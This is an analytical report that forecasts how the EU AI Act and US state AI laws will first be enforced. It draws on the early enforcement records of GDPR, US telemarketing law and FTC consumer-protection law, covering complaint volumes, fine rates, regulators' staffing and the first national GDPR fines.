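# Predicting how AI rules will first be enforced, from the early years of GDPR, robocall and consumer-protection law

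## The laws compared and how a forecast is drawn from them

Laws written specifically for artificial intelligence are only now becoming enforceable. The EU's AI Act, the broadest of them, became enforceable in large part on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Texas and California have had AI statutes in force since January 2026, and Colorado and New York are due to follow in January 2027. Few cases exist under these laws, so any forecast of whom regulators will pursue first, how soon and for how much has to draw on the enforcement of other laws.

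Older laws with a similar role are the obvious basis for forecasting how AI rules will first be enforced. Data protection, telemarketing and consumer-protection rules all apply across the whole economy, and under each, a modest public agency faces a very large number of possible offenders.

### The older regimes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people in the EU. It has applied since 25 May 2018. Each member state has a data protection authority, a national regulator independent of the government, which can investigate, issue warnings, ban a use of data and impose fines. A case can start with a complaint from an individual or a campaign group acting for individuals, a company's own report of a data breach, or an investigation the authority opens on its own initiative. The maximum fine for the most serious violations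 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue for compensation.

Under GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. For many large US technology companies, that country is Ireland. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) describes a case in which this arrangement worked badly. Shortly before GDPR took effect, Meta rewrote its terms of service so that the legal basis for its personalised advertising would be a contract with users instead of their consent. The Irish authority's draft decision accepted this, but other national authorities objected. The European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, overruled the Irish authority, which then fined Meta €390 million.

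The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, one of two overlapping parts of US telemarketing law, restricts automated and prerecorded calls. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, writes the detailed rules and can impose fines, which since 2019 may include up to $10,000 extra for each intentional illegal robocall. State attorneys general can sue, and the Act's private right of action lets people who receive illegal calls sue without waiting for a regulator. The caller then owes them statutory damages, which are fixed by the Act and need no proof of financial loss, of $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the breach was wilful. The Act doesn't cap the total, so a million illegal calls create a liability of $500 million on paper.

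The other part is the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1995. It bans deceptive sales calls and, since 2003, most sales calls to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation at the level set in 2025. Private parties can sue only if they lost more than $50,000. Enforcement is loosely complaint-driven, because the agencies pick targets from the huge number of unwanted calls that consumers report but don't have to act on any single complaint.

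The FTC's general power comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The ban is not limited to particular technologies, so the agency could use it against AI companies without a new statute. The FTC decides when to investigate, often after complaints or press reports. However, it generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first breach of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court closed its main route to refunds for consumers. It usually gets an order, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if the company later breaks it. Every state has its own version of section 5. State attorneys general enforce these laws, often with penalties for a first offence, and many states also let consumers sue.

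### The AI rules to be forecast

The AI Act takes effect in stages. It bans a short list of practices, such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and many other products. It requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and AI-generated content to be marked as such. Its longest chapter covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, moved several of the dates and changed the division of powers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both changes in a marked-up text.

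The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole supervisor of providers of general-purpose AI models. Since the Omnibus, it also supervises most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI systems inside the platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large. National market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the market, supervise nearly everything else. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, but a national authority supervises a hiring tool that another firm builds on the same model.

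| Rule | Applies from | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Time to correct a breach | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited practices | 2 Feb 2025; two added bans from 2 Dec 2026 | AI Office or national authorities | €35m or 7% of turnover | None as of right | Enforceable since 2 Aug 2026 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025; older models by 2 Aug 2027 | AI Office | €15m or 3% of turnover | None as of right | Enforceable since 2 Aug 2026 |
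| AI Act: transparency | 2 Aug 2026; machine-readable marking by older systems from 2 Dec 2026 | AI Office or national authorities | €15m or 3% of turnover | None as of right | Enforceable |
| AI Act: high-risk uses (hiring, credit, policing and others) | 2 Dec 2027 | Mostly national authorities | €15m or 3% of turnover | None as of right | Postponed from Aug 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 Aug 2028 | National authorities | €15m or 3% of turnover | None as of right | Postponed from Aug 2027 |
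| Colorado, automated decisions (SB 26-189) | 1 Jan 2027 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 60 days, until 2030 | Rules in preparation; court-approved pause on enforcement |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | 1 Jan 2026 | Attorney general | $12,000 per curable violation, $200,000 per incurable one | 60 days | In force |
| California, frontier developers (SB 53) | 1 Jan 2026 | Attorney general | $1m per violation | None | In force |
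| California, automated decisions (privacy regulations) | 1 Jan 2027 | Privacy agency and attorney general | About $2,700 per violation, $8,000 if intentional | None as of right | Final, not yet applicable |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 Jan 2027 | Attorney general | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | None | Signed and amended, not yet applicable |

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a large company is the fixed euro amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A start-up with €2 million in turnover therefore risks at most €140,000 for a prohibited practice, while GDPR's ceiling for the same firm is €20 million. A model provider with €10 billion in turnover faces up to €300 million under the general-purpose rules and up to €400 million under GDPR. The 7% figure that tends to make headlines covers only the prohibited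 practices.

The prohibitions also have more than one possible start date. They have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on penalties since August 2025, but the chapter that gives authorities their investigative powers applied only from August 2026, and the Commission dates enforcement from then. A forecast of the time to first fine should measure from the date a rule becomes enforceable to the first fine under it. Counting from February 2025 would overstate that time by eighteen months.

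The US state laws differ considerably in what they cover. Texas bans a few intentional uses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers, which must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado's law and California's privacy regulations cover software that makes or helps make decisions about jobs, loans or university places. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that California's regulations apply only where the software substantially replaces human judgement, and only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds. Colorado's law also covers tools that merely assist, and it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, so the state's attorney general has far more possible targets.

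None of the four attorney-general statutes in the table lets individuals sue over a breach. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots does allow such suits, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and the state has since added duties for chatbots available to children, such as age checks and documented risk assessments, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

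Colorado is the hardest of these to put a date on. Its legislature passed the first comprehensive US state AI law in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the old law on 9 April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, in its first attempt to strike down a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed to hold off on enforcing the law, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

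The judge's order pausing enforcement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), bars even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides xAI's motion. It also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the pause was still in effect. If it lasts into the new year, companies will have duties from 1 January that the only official enforcer cannot act on.

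Even without the pause, Colorado's first cases would probably be few. The attorney general has to give 60 days' notice where a breach looks curable. According to the Colorado General Assembly's (2026) fiscal note on a version of the bill from 6 May, a company that fixes the problem in time escapes civil penalties, though the attorney general may still seek a court order against future breaches. Knowing or repeated violations don't require notice. Weiser's department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the statement is not binding and defines nothing. The objection is fair, particularly as Weiser leaves office in January 2027. But if the department keeps to this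 policy, it will mostly pursue cases where the company has no right to a cure period, so the 60 days would do more to reduce the number of minor cases than to delay the first serious one.

A lawsuit does not always delay a law. xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect on 1 August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The court refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

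### Forecasting from a reference class

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed in the 1970s that people predict badly when they reason only from the details of the case in front of them. Planners think through the steps of their own project and leave out how long similar projects took. Reference-class forecasting, which the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned into a working procedure for large construction projects, begins with past cases instead. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to serve as a starting point, and then finds the base rate, which is how often, or how fast, the event happened in that class. Only after that, the forecaster adjusts for known differences, giving a reason and a direction for each one.

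The right reference class for AI rules depends on the question. GDPR's national authorities are a sensible class for forecasting how quickly new EU regulators will issue a first fine, but a poor one for forecasting whether Texas will collect its penalties. The record of US attorneys general and telemarketing cases is a much closer match for the Texas question.

One main mistake in choosing laws for comparison is to include only those that produced famous fines. GDPR comes to mind because of its fines, so it is not representative of new technology laws. A fair sample also includes laws that led to little or no enforcement, such as Colorado's 2024 Act. Legislators promoted it as a landmark and companies spent two years preparing for it, but it will never produce a fine because the state repealed it first. A forecast that leaves out such laws only estimates how enforcement goes once a law has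 survived and its regulator is active.

The other mistake is to treat a handful of laws as a large sample. Suppose five older laws had each produced a fine within two years, for a raw base rate of 100%. If the true share for laws of this kind were only 55%, five out of five would happen about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The forecast for a sixth law is then (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 86%, which is still confident but allows for a different outcome.

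GDPR has produced thousands of fines, but they all come from one law. Its 27 national systems share a text, a start date and a coordinating board, so their outcomes resemble each other. Statisticians discount such clusters with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between them. Nobody has measured ρ for GDPR, but with an illustrative value of 0.3, the 27 countries count as about three independent observations (27 / 8.8). The fines are therefore good evidence of how GDPR penalties vary in size, but much weaker evidence of whether the next law will be enforced at all.

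### Where GDPR and the AI Act differ

GDPR is the law most similar to the AI Act, so most adjustments to the forecast start from the differences between the two. As Zhou puts it, GDPR is a law of fundamental rights and the AI Act is a law of product safety. Some of the practical differences between them follow from this, and others are separate.

- Breaches are harder to see from outside. A person whose request for their own data goes unanswered knows it. Almost nobody outside a company can tell that a model's technical documentation is incomplete. This points to fewer complaints per breach and to more cases that begin with a request for information, a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers.

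- Complaints carry less weight. A data protection authority has to handle each complaint, and the complainant can go to court if it does not. Anyone may complain about an AI system under the AI Act, but the authority need only take the complaint into account in its market checks. For general-purpose models the Act gives a formal right of complaint only to downstream providers, the companies that build products on them. Staff can use the AI Office's whistleblower channel, and an official panel of 60 independent experts can send it alerts.

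- The AI Act has no one-stop shop. A national authority can restrict a risky system on its own market, and the measure stands unless another authority or the Commission objects within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice. That removes the Irish bottleneck. Zhou expected GDPR's inconsistency to recur all the same, because both laws lean on national authorities. The Omnibus has since weakened that prediction for the biggest chatbot makers by moving their systems to the AI Office. It still looks right for everyone else.

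- Correction tends to come before punishment. Market surveillance authorities can order a fix, a withdrawal or a recall, and the AI Office can close a case by making a company's own promises binding. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool. All of this pushes the expected number of early fines down.

- Many of the enforcers are new. Data protection authorities had existed for years when GDPR arrived. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI Act authorities and contact points, yet Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found only eight of 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. Data protection authorities will fill part of the gap, since the Act makes them the default choice for high-risk AI in areas such as policing and migration.

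- GDPR applied in full on a single day. The AI Act leaves older general-purpose models until August 2027, and high-risk systems already on sale when their rules begin mostly stay outside those rules unless their design changes significantly. The pool of possible offenders starts small, and it grows as companies replace their products.

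## How cases begin and how few end in a fine

A regulator can look for breaches itself or wait for someone to report them. The standard account of this choice comes from a political science paper, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which sets out to explain how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency decisions on its own initiative, to catch violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, it creates procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions, and steps in when one of them complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, and that many scholars had mistaken this preference for neglect. With police patrols, Congress spends much of its time on decisions that turn out to be fine, and it misses violations outside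 its sample. With fire alarms, the people affected do the searching, using their own time and money.

The theory also applies to regulators watching companies, though the burdens differ. A regulator that patrols has to choose its targets and build each case from nothing. It needs staff who know the industry well enough to guess where the problems are, and many of its inspections will find little. Complaints make problems easier to detect, but staff have to read, sort and answer them, and the regulator's agenda then depends on what people happen to notice. Members of Congress can ignore complaints that don't interest them, but a regulator often can't, because the law may require it to respond.

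Alarms also differ in how informative they are. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) addresses this problem in its reworking of the theory. For example, a regulator that receives a thousand complaints about marketing emails learns nothing from them about the security of hospital records.

Companies reporting themselves are a third source of cases, one that neither metaphor quite fits. Under GDPR, a company that discovers a data breach generally has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

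### GDPR's caseload

About nine months after GDPR took effect, authorities in 31 countries (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) had registered 206,326 cases, according to the European Data Protection Board's *First overview on the implementation of the GDPR*. Of these, 94,622 (46%) came from complaints and 64,684 (31%) from companies' own breach notifications.

The remaining 47,020 cases had other origins. Few of them can have been serious own-initiative investigations, since the authorities opened only slightly more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative in the first five and a half years.

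So nearly four in five cases began with a submission from outside the authority. Cross-border cases, which go through the one-stop shop, followed the same pattern. Of the 281 in the authorities' shared register, 194 started with a complaint from an individual. By then, the authorities had reached final decisions in six one-stop-shop procedures.

Purely national cases moved faster. Authorities had closed 52% of the 72,883 cases whose status they reported, but authorities in only 11 countries had fined anybody. *GDPR at One*, a paper from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that in the GDPR's first year the Austrian authority investigated each of the more than 1,600 complaints it received and opened 143 further cases itself. It issued 11 fines and eight warnings.

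Complaints kept coming after the publicity around the new law faded. They arrived at an annual rate of about 126,000 in the first nine months, and five years later the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) still put the figure at over 100,000 a year. The same report gives the totals since 2018: over 20,000 own-initiative investigations, over 20,000 complaints that ended in an amicable settlement, and over 6,680 fines.

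### Two ways to get to about one per cent

The Commission's report gives complaints as an annual rate and fines as a running total of 6,680. The data cover May 2018 to about November 2023, roughly five and a half years. At 100,000 complaints a year, that is about 550,000 complaints, so fines come to about 1.2% of complaints. The true share is probably lower, because 100,000 is a minimum. In 2022 the five busiest countries alone received about 103,600 complaints.

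noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, did its own calculation from the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023. It found that on average 1.3% of cases ended in a fine, as noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports. Its denominator is wider, since it counts own-initiative investigations as well as complaints.

Adding the 20,000 own-initiative investigations to the 550,000 complaints lowers the percentage from 1.2% to 1.17%, so the wider denominator can't explain why noyb's figure is higher, at 1.3%. noyb may have averaged the national rates, which would give Slovakia, where 6.84% of cases ended in a fine, as much weight as Germany. The difference could also come from noyb using the yearly numbers each authority reported, while the 550,000 above comes from a round figure. Either way, the gap between 1.2% and 1.3% is too small to matter for a forecast.

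More importantly, neither percentage is the chance that a given complaint leads to a fine. Some of the 6,680 fines came from breach notifications or own-initiative investigations, so dividing all fines by complaints overstates how often complaints lead to fines. Grouping has the opposite effect, because authorities sometimes combine hundreds of complaints about the same practice into one investigation and deal with them all in one fine. Complaints from 2023 also had little time to lead to fines by the end of that year.

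Neither denominator includes breach notifications, which made up almost a third of the early caseload. If companies kept sending about 0.68 notifications per complaint, as they did at first, including them would lower the share of all cases that end in a fine to about 0.7%.

noyb reads the low rate as a failure of will. Its founder, Max Schrems, argues that only data protection authorities "can't be motivated to actually enforce the law", and the group contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022, against 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of the country that year.

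The comparison is poor. The speeding figure has no denominator, and a speed camera is about as pure an example of a police patrol as exists, since it checks every passing car and records the evidence automatically. A fairer comparison would use the share of residents' calls to the police about fast drivers that result in a ticket. noyb's argument is stronger for breaches such as unanswered requests for personal data, which authorities could in principle handle quickly and in a standard way.

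A regulator that rarely fines can still impose large sums in total. Ireland fined in only 0.26% of cases by noyb's count, close to the bottom of the list, yet it accounts for two-thirds of the total value of GDPR fines.

### What happens to the other cases

An authority that finds a breach has several options short of a fine. It can issue a warning about a planned use of data, or a reprimand for a breach that has already happened. It can order the company to answer a person's request, delete data or change its practices by a deadline. It can also ban a use of data. The Commission found that authorities used fines most often, followed by warnings, reprimands and orders to comply.

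Even formal decisions are uncommon. According to national figures in EDPB (2023), 24 authorities together took about 6,750 decisions using any corrective power in 2022, including fines. Just five countries accounted for 103,600 complaints, so there was at most one formal decision for every 15 complaints. Fines averaged about 1,200 a year over the whole period, so formal decisions were several times more common than fines.

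The five countries with the most complaints differ greatly. The complaint numbers below are from the European Commission, the staff and decision numbers are from the EDPB, and the ratios are calculated from these numbers.

| Country, 2022 | Complaints | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Complaints per staff member | Decisions using corrective powers | Decisions per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
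| Germany | 32,300 | 1,046 | 31 | 3,261 | 10.1 |
| Italy | 30,880 | 148 | 209 | 222 | 0.7 |
| Spain | 15,128 | 218 | 69 | 774 | 5.1 |
| Netherlands | 13,133 | 174 | 76 | 17 | 0.1 |
| France | 12,193 | 270 | 45 | 178 | 1.5 |

The last column is approximate, since a decision in 2022 may concern an older complaint or a case that began some other way. But no plausible correction would close the gap between Spain and the Netherlands. Their authorities had similar numbers of complaints per employee, but the Spanish one took 45 times as many formal decisions. About half of the Spanish decisions included a fine.

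The Italian row suggests that staffing matters, but staffing can't be the whole explanation. noyb points out that the Dutch authority's budget rose 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. National habits and procedures seem to matter at least as much as resources, and a forecast for the EU as a whole will be wrong for most member countries.

Most of the remaining complaints end without any formal finding. Some end in an amicable settlement, in which the company gives the complainant what they asked for and the authority closes the file. The European Commission reports over 20,000 settlements, equivalent to nearly 4% of complaints, or about three for every fine. Authorities in Austria, Hungary, Luxembourg and Ireland use them most, while about half of the member states have never used them.

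The count of 20,000 is uncertain, because the full text accompanying *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives only several hundred settlements for each of those four countries. Authorities may be counting different things, since they could disagree on whether a company that gives way after an informal call has settled.

Authorities reject some complaints, people drop others, and some turn out to involve no breach. Others are still open. The median time from receipt to closure was one month in Denmark and a month and a half in Spain, but it reached a year elsewhere. In Ireland the median was three months but the average was 5.5, because a minority of cases took far longer. These figures leave out every complaint that is still open, so they make authorities with a backlog look faster than they are.

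### How the duty to handle complaints crowds out investigations

Between June 2022 and June 2023, researchers for the FRA conducted 70 interviews with staff of the data protection authorities in all 27 member states. At most authorities, they spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official who worked on complaints, investigations or sanctions.

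Most officials the FRA interviewed said that GDPR required them to respond to every complaint and that they lacked the time and staff. Many authorities therefore put complaints first and neglected other work, including advice to lawmakers, public information and own-initiative investigations. "We are dealing with trees, instead of the forest," one official said. Another said that most of their cases were disputes between two private individuals, although the law was designed for large companies. At one authority, complaints had risen 80% in two years.

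Staff shortages made this worse. The authorities were growing, some of them quickly. According to the EDPB, Ireland's went from 145 staff in 2020 to 220 in 2023, and Germany's from 912 to 1,100. Even so, 23 authorities described themselves as understaffed in 2023. Interviewees in only six countries thought they had enough staff. In at least eight, interviewees said technical specialists left for better-paid private jobs once the authority had trained them.

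People who work for an agency have an interest in saying that it needs more money, and the study recorded their views without auditing their workloads. At two authorities, legal officers said that a lack of resources kept them from opening certain investigations, while their managers said that resources were sufficient. The shortage the officers described may therefore reflect how managers chose to use resources. Denmark's experience also suggests that such choices matter. Its authority reorganised how it processed complaints and cut handling times from between two and four years in 2015 to under a year in 2022, which left more time for preventive work.

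The legal duty is also looser than many interviewees suggested. GDPR requires authorities to handle each complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate", and inform the complainant of progress and outcome. The authority therefore largely decides how deeply to investigate. In *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), the EU Court of Justice confirmed that an authority that finds a breach need not impose a fine or any other corrective measure if none is necessary.

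The authority can't discard the complaint, however. In a 2025 judgment on an Austrian who had filed 77 complaints in about 20 months, the same court held that a high number alone does not make complaints excessive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?* notes that the Commission also opened infringement procedures against Finland and Sweden over the right to go to court when an authority fails to handle a complaint. Authorities must therefore process every complaint but can choose how to end it, which explains much of why so many complaints produce so few fines.

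The authorities can reasonably answer critics who count only fines that most complainants want access to their data or want it deleted, and that a settlement or an order can achieve this sooner than a penalty procedure. One official told the FRA that a single call to the company often resolved a complaint. Some interviewees regarded litigation as a last resort even when they were handling a complaint.

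This argument is convincing for the person who complained, but less so for the company's other customers, who may have the same problem and never hear about the phone call. A private fix also gives other companies no reason to change. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said that fines against other organisations would influence compliance at their own. The survey deserves some discount because a campaign group ran it and it measured stated reactions, but the authorities' own staff told the FRA much the same thing. One said that before GDPR they dealt with junior IT employees, and now they meet directors and lawyers. The phone calls seem to work because companies can be fined, so an authority can settle most of its cases only if it occasionally fines someone.

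Authorities kept opening investigations on their own initiative, about one for every 27 complaints they received over the whole period. German authorities opened 7,647 and Hungary's opened 3,332. The Hungarian total was more than twice France's 1,571, although the Hungarian authority has less than half as many staff. An "investigation" in these statistics can evidently be anything from a quick check to an inquiry lasting years, so the totals are a poor measure of how much authorities look for violations without waiting for complaints.

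### Millions of complaints and no duty to answer

The FTC is free to ignore any single complaint. It receives far more of them about unwanted sales calls than the EU's authorities receive about data protection. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) records 2,618,077 complaints in the year to 30 September 2025, or about 7,200 a day. The EU's data protection authorities together receive roughly 300 a day. About 1.6 million of the US complaints concerned robocalls and 800,000 concerned live callers. In the rest, the consumer didn't say which.

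People report unwanted calls to the FTC through a short online form or by phone. They say whether the call was a recording and may pick a topic, such as debt reduction, the most common in 2025. The agency checks that their number was on the Do Not Call Registry before it accepts a complaint about a live caller, but it doesn't verify the other details. The report then goes into Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement officials across the country can search.

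A report to the FTC is almost useless to the person who files it, because nobody is obliged to stop that particular caller. It is much more useful to investigators. A single report proves little, but several thousand reports of the same pitch in the same month point to a target, and each person who filed one may be a witness to a separate violation. The FTC can therefore detect violations with little effort and still choose which callers to pursue.

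One weakness of the method is that nobody can hold the agency to account for the complaints it ignores. Another is that the number of complaints depends on people's willingness to report as well as on callers' behaviour. Complaints in fiscal 2025 were about 48% below the five million of 2021, though up about a quarter from 2024. The FTC presents the drop since 2021 as a fall in unwanted calls. That is probably partly right, since the drop was steepest for robocalls, but some people will have stopped reporting, and the complaint data can't show how much of the drop is due to each.

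Under the US model, the share of complaints that end in a fine is almost meaningless, because the FTC never undertook to treat each complaint as a case. If it brought a hundred cases a year from these reports, which would be a lot, the share would be 0.004%, but that wouldn't make it hundreds of times more lenient than a European authority.

### Which AI rules will depend on complaints

The two systems suggest that how AI enforcement begins will depend on who, if anyone, must act on complaints. An enforcer with that duty will spend its time on complaints, and they will largely set its agenda. An enforcer without it will treat complaints as leads and choose its first cases according to its own priorities.

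| Rule | Must the enforcer act on a complaint? | How cases will probably begin |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, applied to AI systems | Yes, and the complainant can go to court | Mostly complaints |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | No | Requests for information that the AI Office decides to send |
| AI Act: prohibited practices and transparency | No, but it must take complaints into account | Complaints and press reports, used as leads |
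| AI Act: high-risk systems | No, but it must take complaints into account | Checks on a chosen sector, and companies' incident reports |
| California, automated decisions | The privacy agency must give reasons but may decline | Complaints, filtered by the agency |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | No | Complaints that the attorney general chooses to take up |
| Colorado, automated decisions; FTC Act, section 5 | No | Press reports and clusters of complaints |
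| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | No | Incident reports, whistleblowers and published safety plans |

On this test, the most complaint-driven AI enforcement in Europe will happen under GDPR, at least for the next few years. Someone who believes that a chatbot has invented facts about them, or that a company trained a model on their photographs, gets much more from a data protection complaint than from one under the AI Act, which may only help regulators plan the next year's inspections. Campaign groups know this and will probably file their complaints under GDPR.

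General-purpose models are at the other extreme. The AI Office decides for itself which providers to question, whatever complaints and tips it receives. A patrol makes most sense when there are few companies to watch, and the Office has a few dozen providers rather than several million businesses. It can look at all the important ones, so the usual objection that a patrol sees only a sample mostly doesn't apply.

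Texas's AI law is unusual because the attorney general can demand documents under it only after receiving a complaint through an online form, which the law requires the attorney general to run. The attorney general has no duty to act on complaints. The complaint requirement is hardly an obstacle to investigating a well-known product, because somebody will always have complained, but it could be one for software that only businesses see. The attorney general can still investigate such software under the state's general consumer law.

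Self-reporting will probably matter less at first under AI laws than it did under GDPR, where 31% of early cases began with a self-report. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already covers the most capable general-purpose models but won't cover high-risk systems until December 2027. The threshold for a serious incident is also much higher than for a data breach, which can be an email sent to the wrong person. In California, developers report under SB 53 to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general brings the cases.

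Active supervision is least likely where one authority has both mandatory and optional tasks. From December 2027, the data protection authorities that supervise AI in policing and migration will have to handle GDPR complaints but can inspect AI systems if they have time. The FRA interviews suggest that complaints will crowd out inspections. Interviewees in nearly ten countries already reported too few technology experts, and people at several authorities were unsure what the AI Act would require of them. Unless governments fund the new work separately, inspections of police and border AI will probably be rare in the countries with the longest complaint backlogs.

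A forecast for complaints about AI under GDPR can start from the rates for all GDPR complaints. About 1% end in a fine and perhaps 5% in any formal decision, though the rates vary widely between countries. Both rates should be lower for complaints to national authorities under the AI Act, because the authorities can set complaints aside more easily and have more ways to correct a product without a penalty. A reasonable guess is that fewer than one in 200 of these complaints will end in a fine over the first three years. A much larger share of the cases that regulators open by choice, including the AI Office's investigations, should end in an order, a binding promise or a fine, because regulators choose cases that look strong or important.

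## Which companies and sectors are targeted first

Complaints start more GDPR cases than anything else, so most early fines punished breaches that an ordinary person could notice. But most of the money came from a handful of cases against technology companies. *GDPR at One Year* (Fennessy, 2019) reports that authorities imposed about €56 million in fines in the first nine months, including a single French fine of €50 million against Google.

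GDPR enforcement still follows this pattern. The many small cases concern security cameras pointed at the street, unanswered requests for personal data, marketing messages and leaked records. The offenders are shops, hospitals, landlords and even private individuals, and the proof may be a photograph or an unanswered email. The few very large cases concern how platforms make money from data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the largest fines came from cases about international data transfers and consent to advertising, not security breaches.

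Regulators also open large cases early but finish them late. After a year the Irish authority had opened 52 formal inquiries, 18 of them into large technology companies, but according to Fennessy it had not yet used its corrective powers in any GDPR case.

### The first national fines

Austria's first GDPR fine, on 12 September 2018, went to a sports betting café that the police had reported. The café's cameras filmed the street and parking spaces outside, it had no adequate signs, and it didn't delete footage within the 72 hours that Austrian law allowed, according to the Austrian data protection authority's *First Austrian Fine* (2018). The café was ordered to pay €5,280, made up of a €4,800 fine and €480 in costs, according to *Erkenntnis 2020/5/12 Ro 2019/04/0229* (2020), a ruling by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court. Half of the fine was for breaching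 GDPR itself, and the other half was for breaching Austrian camera rules. The courts annulled all of it because the authority had never said whose conduct it was attributing to the company.

The authority had imposed no higher fine by the end of 2018, according to its newsletter, DSB (2019). Other early Austrian fines also concerned cameras. A resident received a €2,200 fine for filming the shared areas of an apartment complex (GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Private person* entry), and a kebab restaurant received a €1,800 fine, which a court cut to €1,500 (GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Kebab restaurant* entry).

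Portugal's first fine was much bigger, €400,000 against the public hospital of Barreiro-Montijo. The hospital had 296 doctors but 985 accounts with a doctor's access to patient records. Bairrão writes in *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal* that inspectors went there in July 2018 after the doctors' association notified them. Sharma, in *GDPR Case Study*, traces the case to a newspaper article in which a doctors' union raised the problem, and adds that the inspectors found a test profile for technical staff with unrestricted access. The hospital argued that the health ministry had supplied the software. The authority replied, in effect, that whoever uses a system has to make sure it complies. Buyers of AI tools will hear the same argument.

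The first German case began when the company reported itself. Hackers stole the data of about 330,000 users of Knuddels, a social media app, in July 2018 and published it in September. Knuddels notified the authority in Baden-Württemberg on 8 September and admitted that it had stored passwords in plain text. It had used them in a filter that stopped users from sending their passwords to strangers. On 21 November the authority fined it €20,000. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2018), the company's cooperation kept the fine low, and the case cost it a six-figure sum in total, including the security improvements.

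German law complicates fines that follow a company's own breach report, because the authority needs the company's consent to use facts from the report to fine it. IAPP's *Germany's first fine under the GDPR offers enforcement insights* found it unclear whether the authority that issued the fine had applied this rule. The head of the authority doubted that the rule was compatible with EU law.

In March 2019, Poland's data protection authority issued its first GDPR fine, PLN 943,000 (about €220,000), to a company that had built a commercial database from public business registers. The National Law Review identifies the company as Bisnode Polska. GDPR required it to tell people that it held their data. It emailed those whose email addresses it had, but for more than six million others it only put a notice on its website. Of about 90,000 people who were told, over 12,000 objected to the use of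 their data, according to the EDPB's *First fine imposed by the President of the Personal Data Protection Office* (2019). The company said that registered letters would cost more than PLN 33 million, and the authority answered that the law didn't require registered post. The published accounts mention no complaint, and CMS's *First fine for GDPR infringement in Poland* notes that the fine followed the authority's own inspection.

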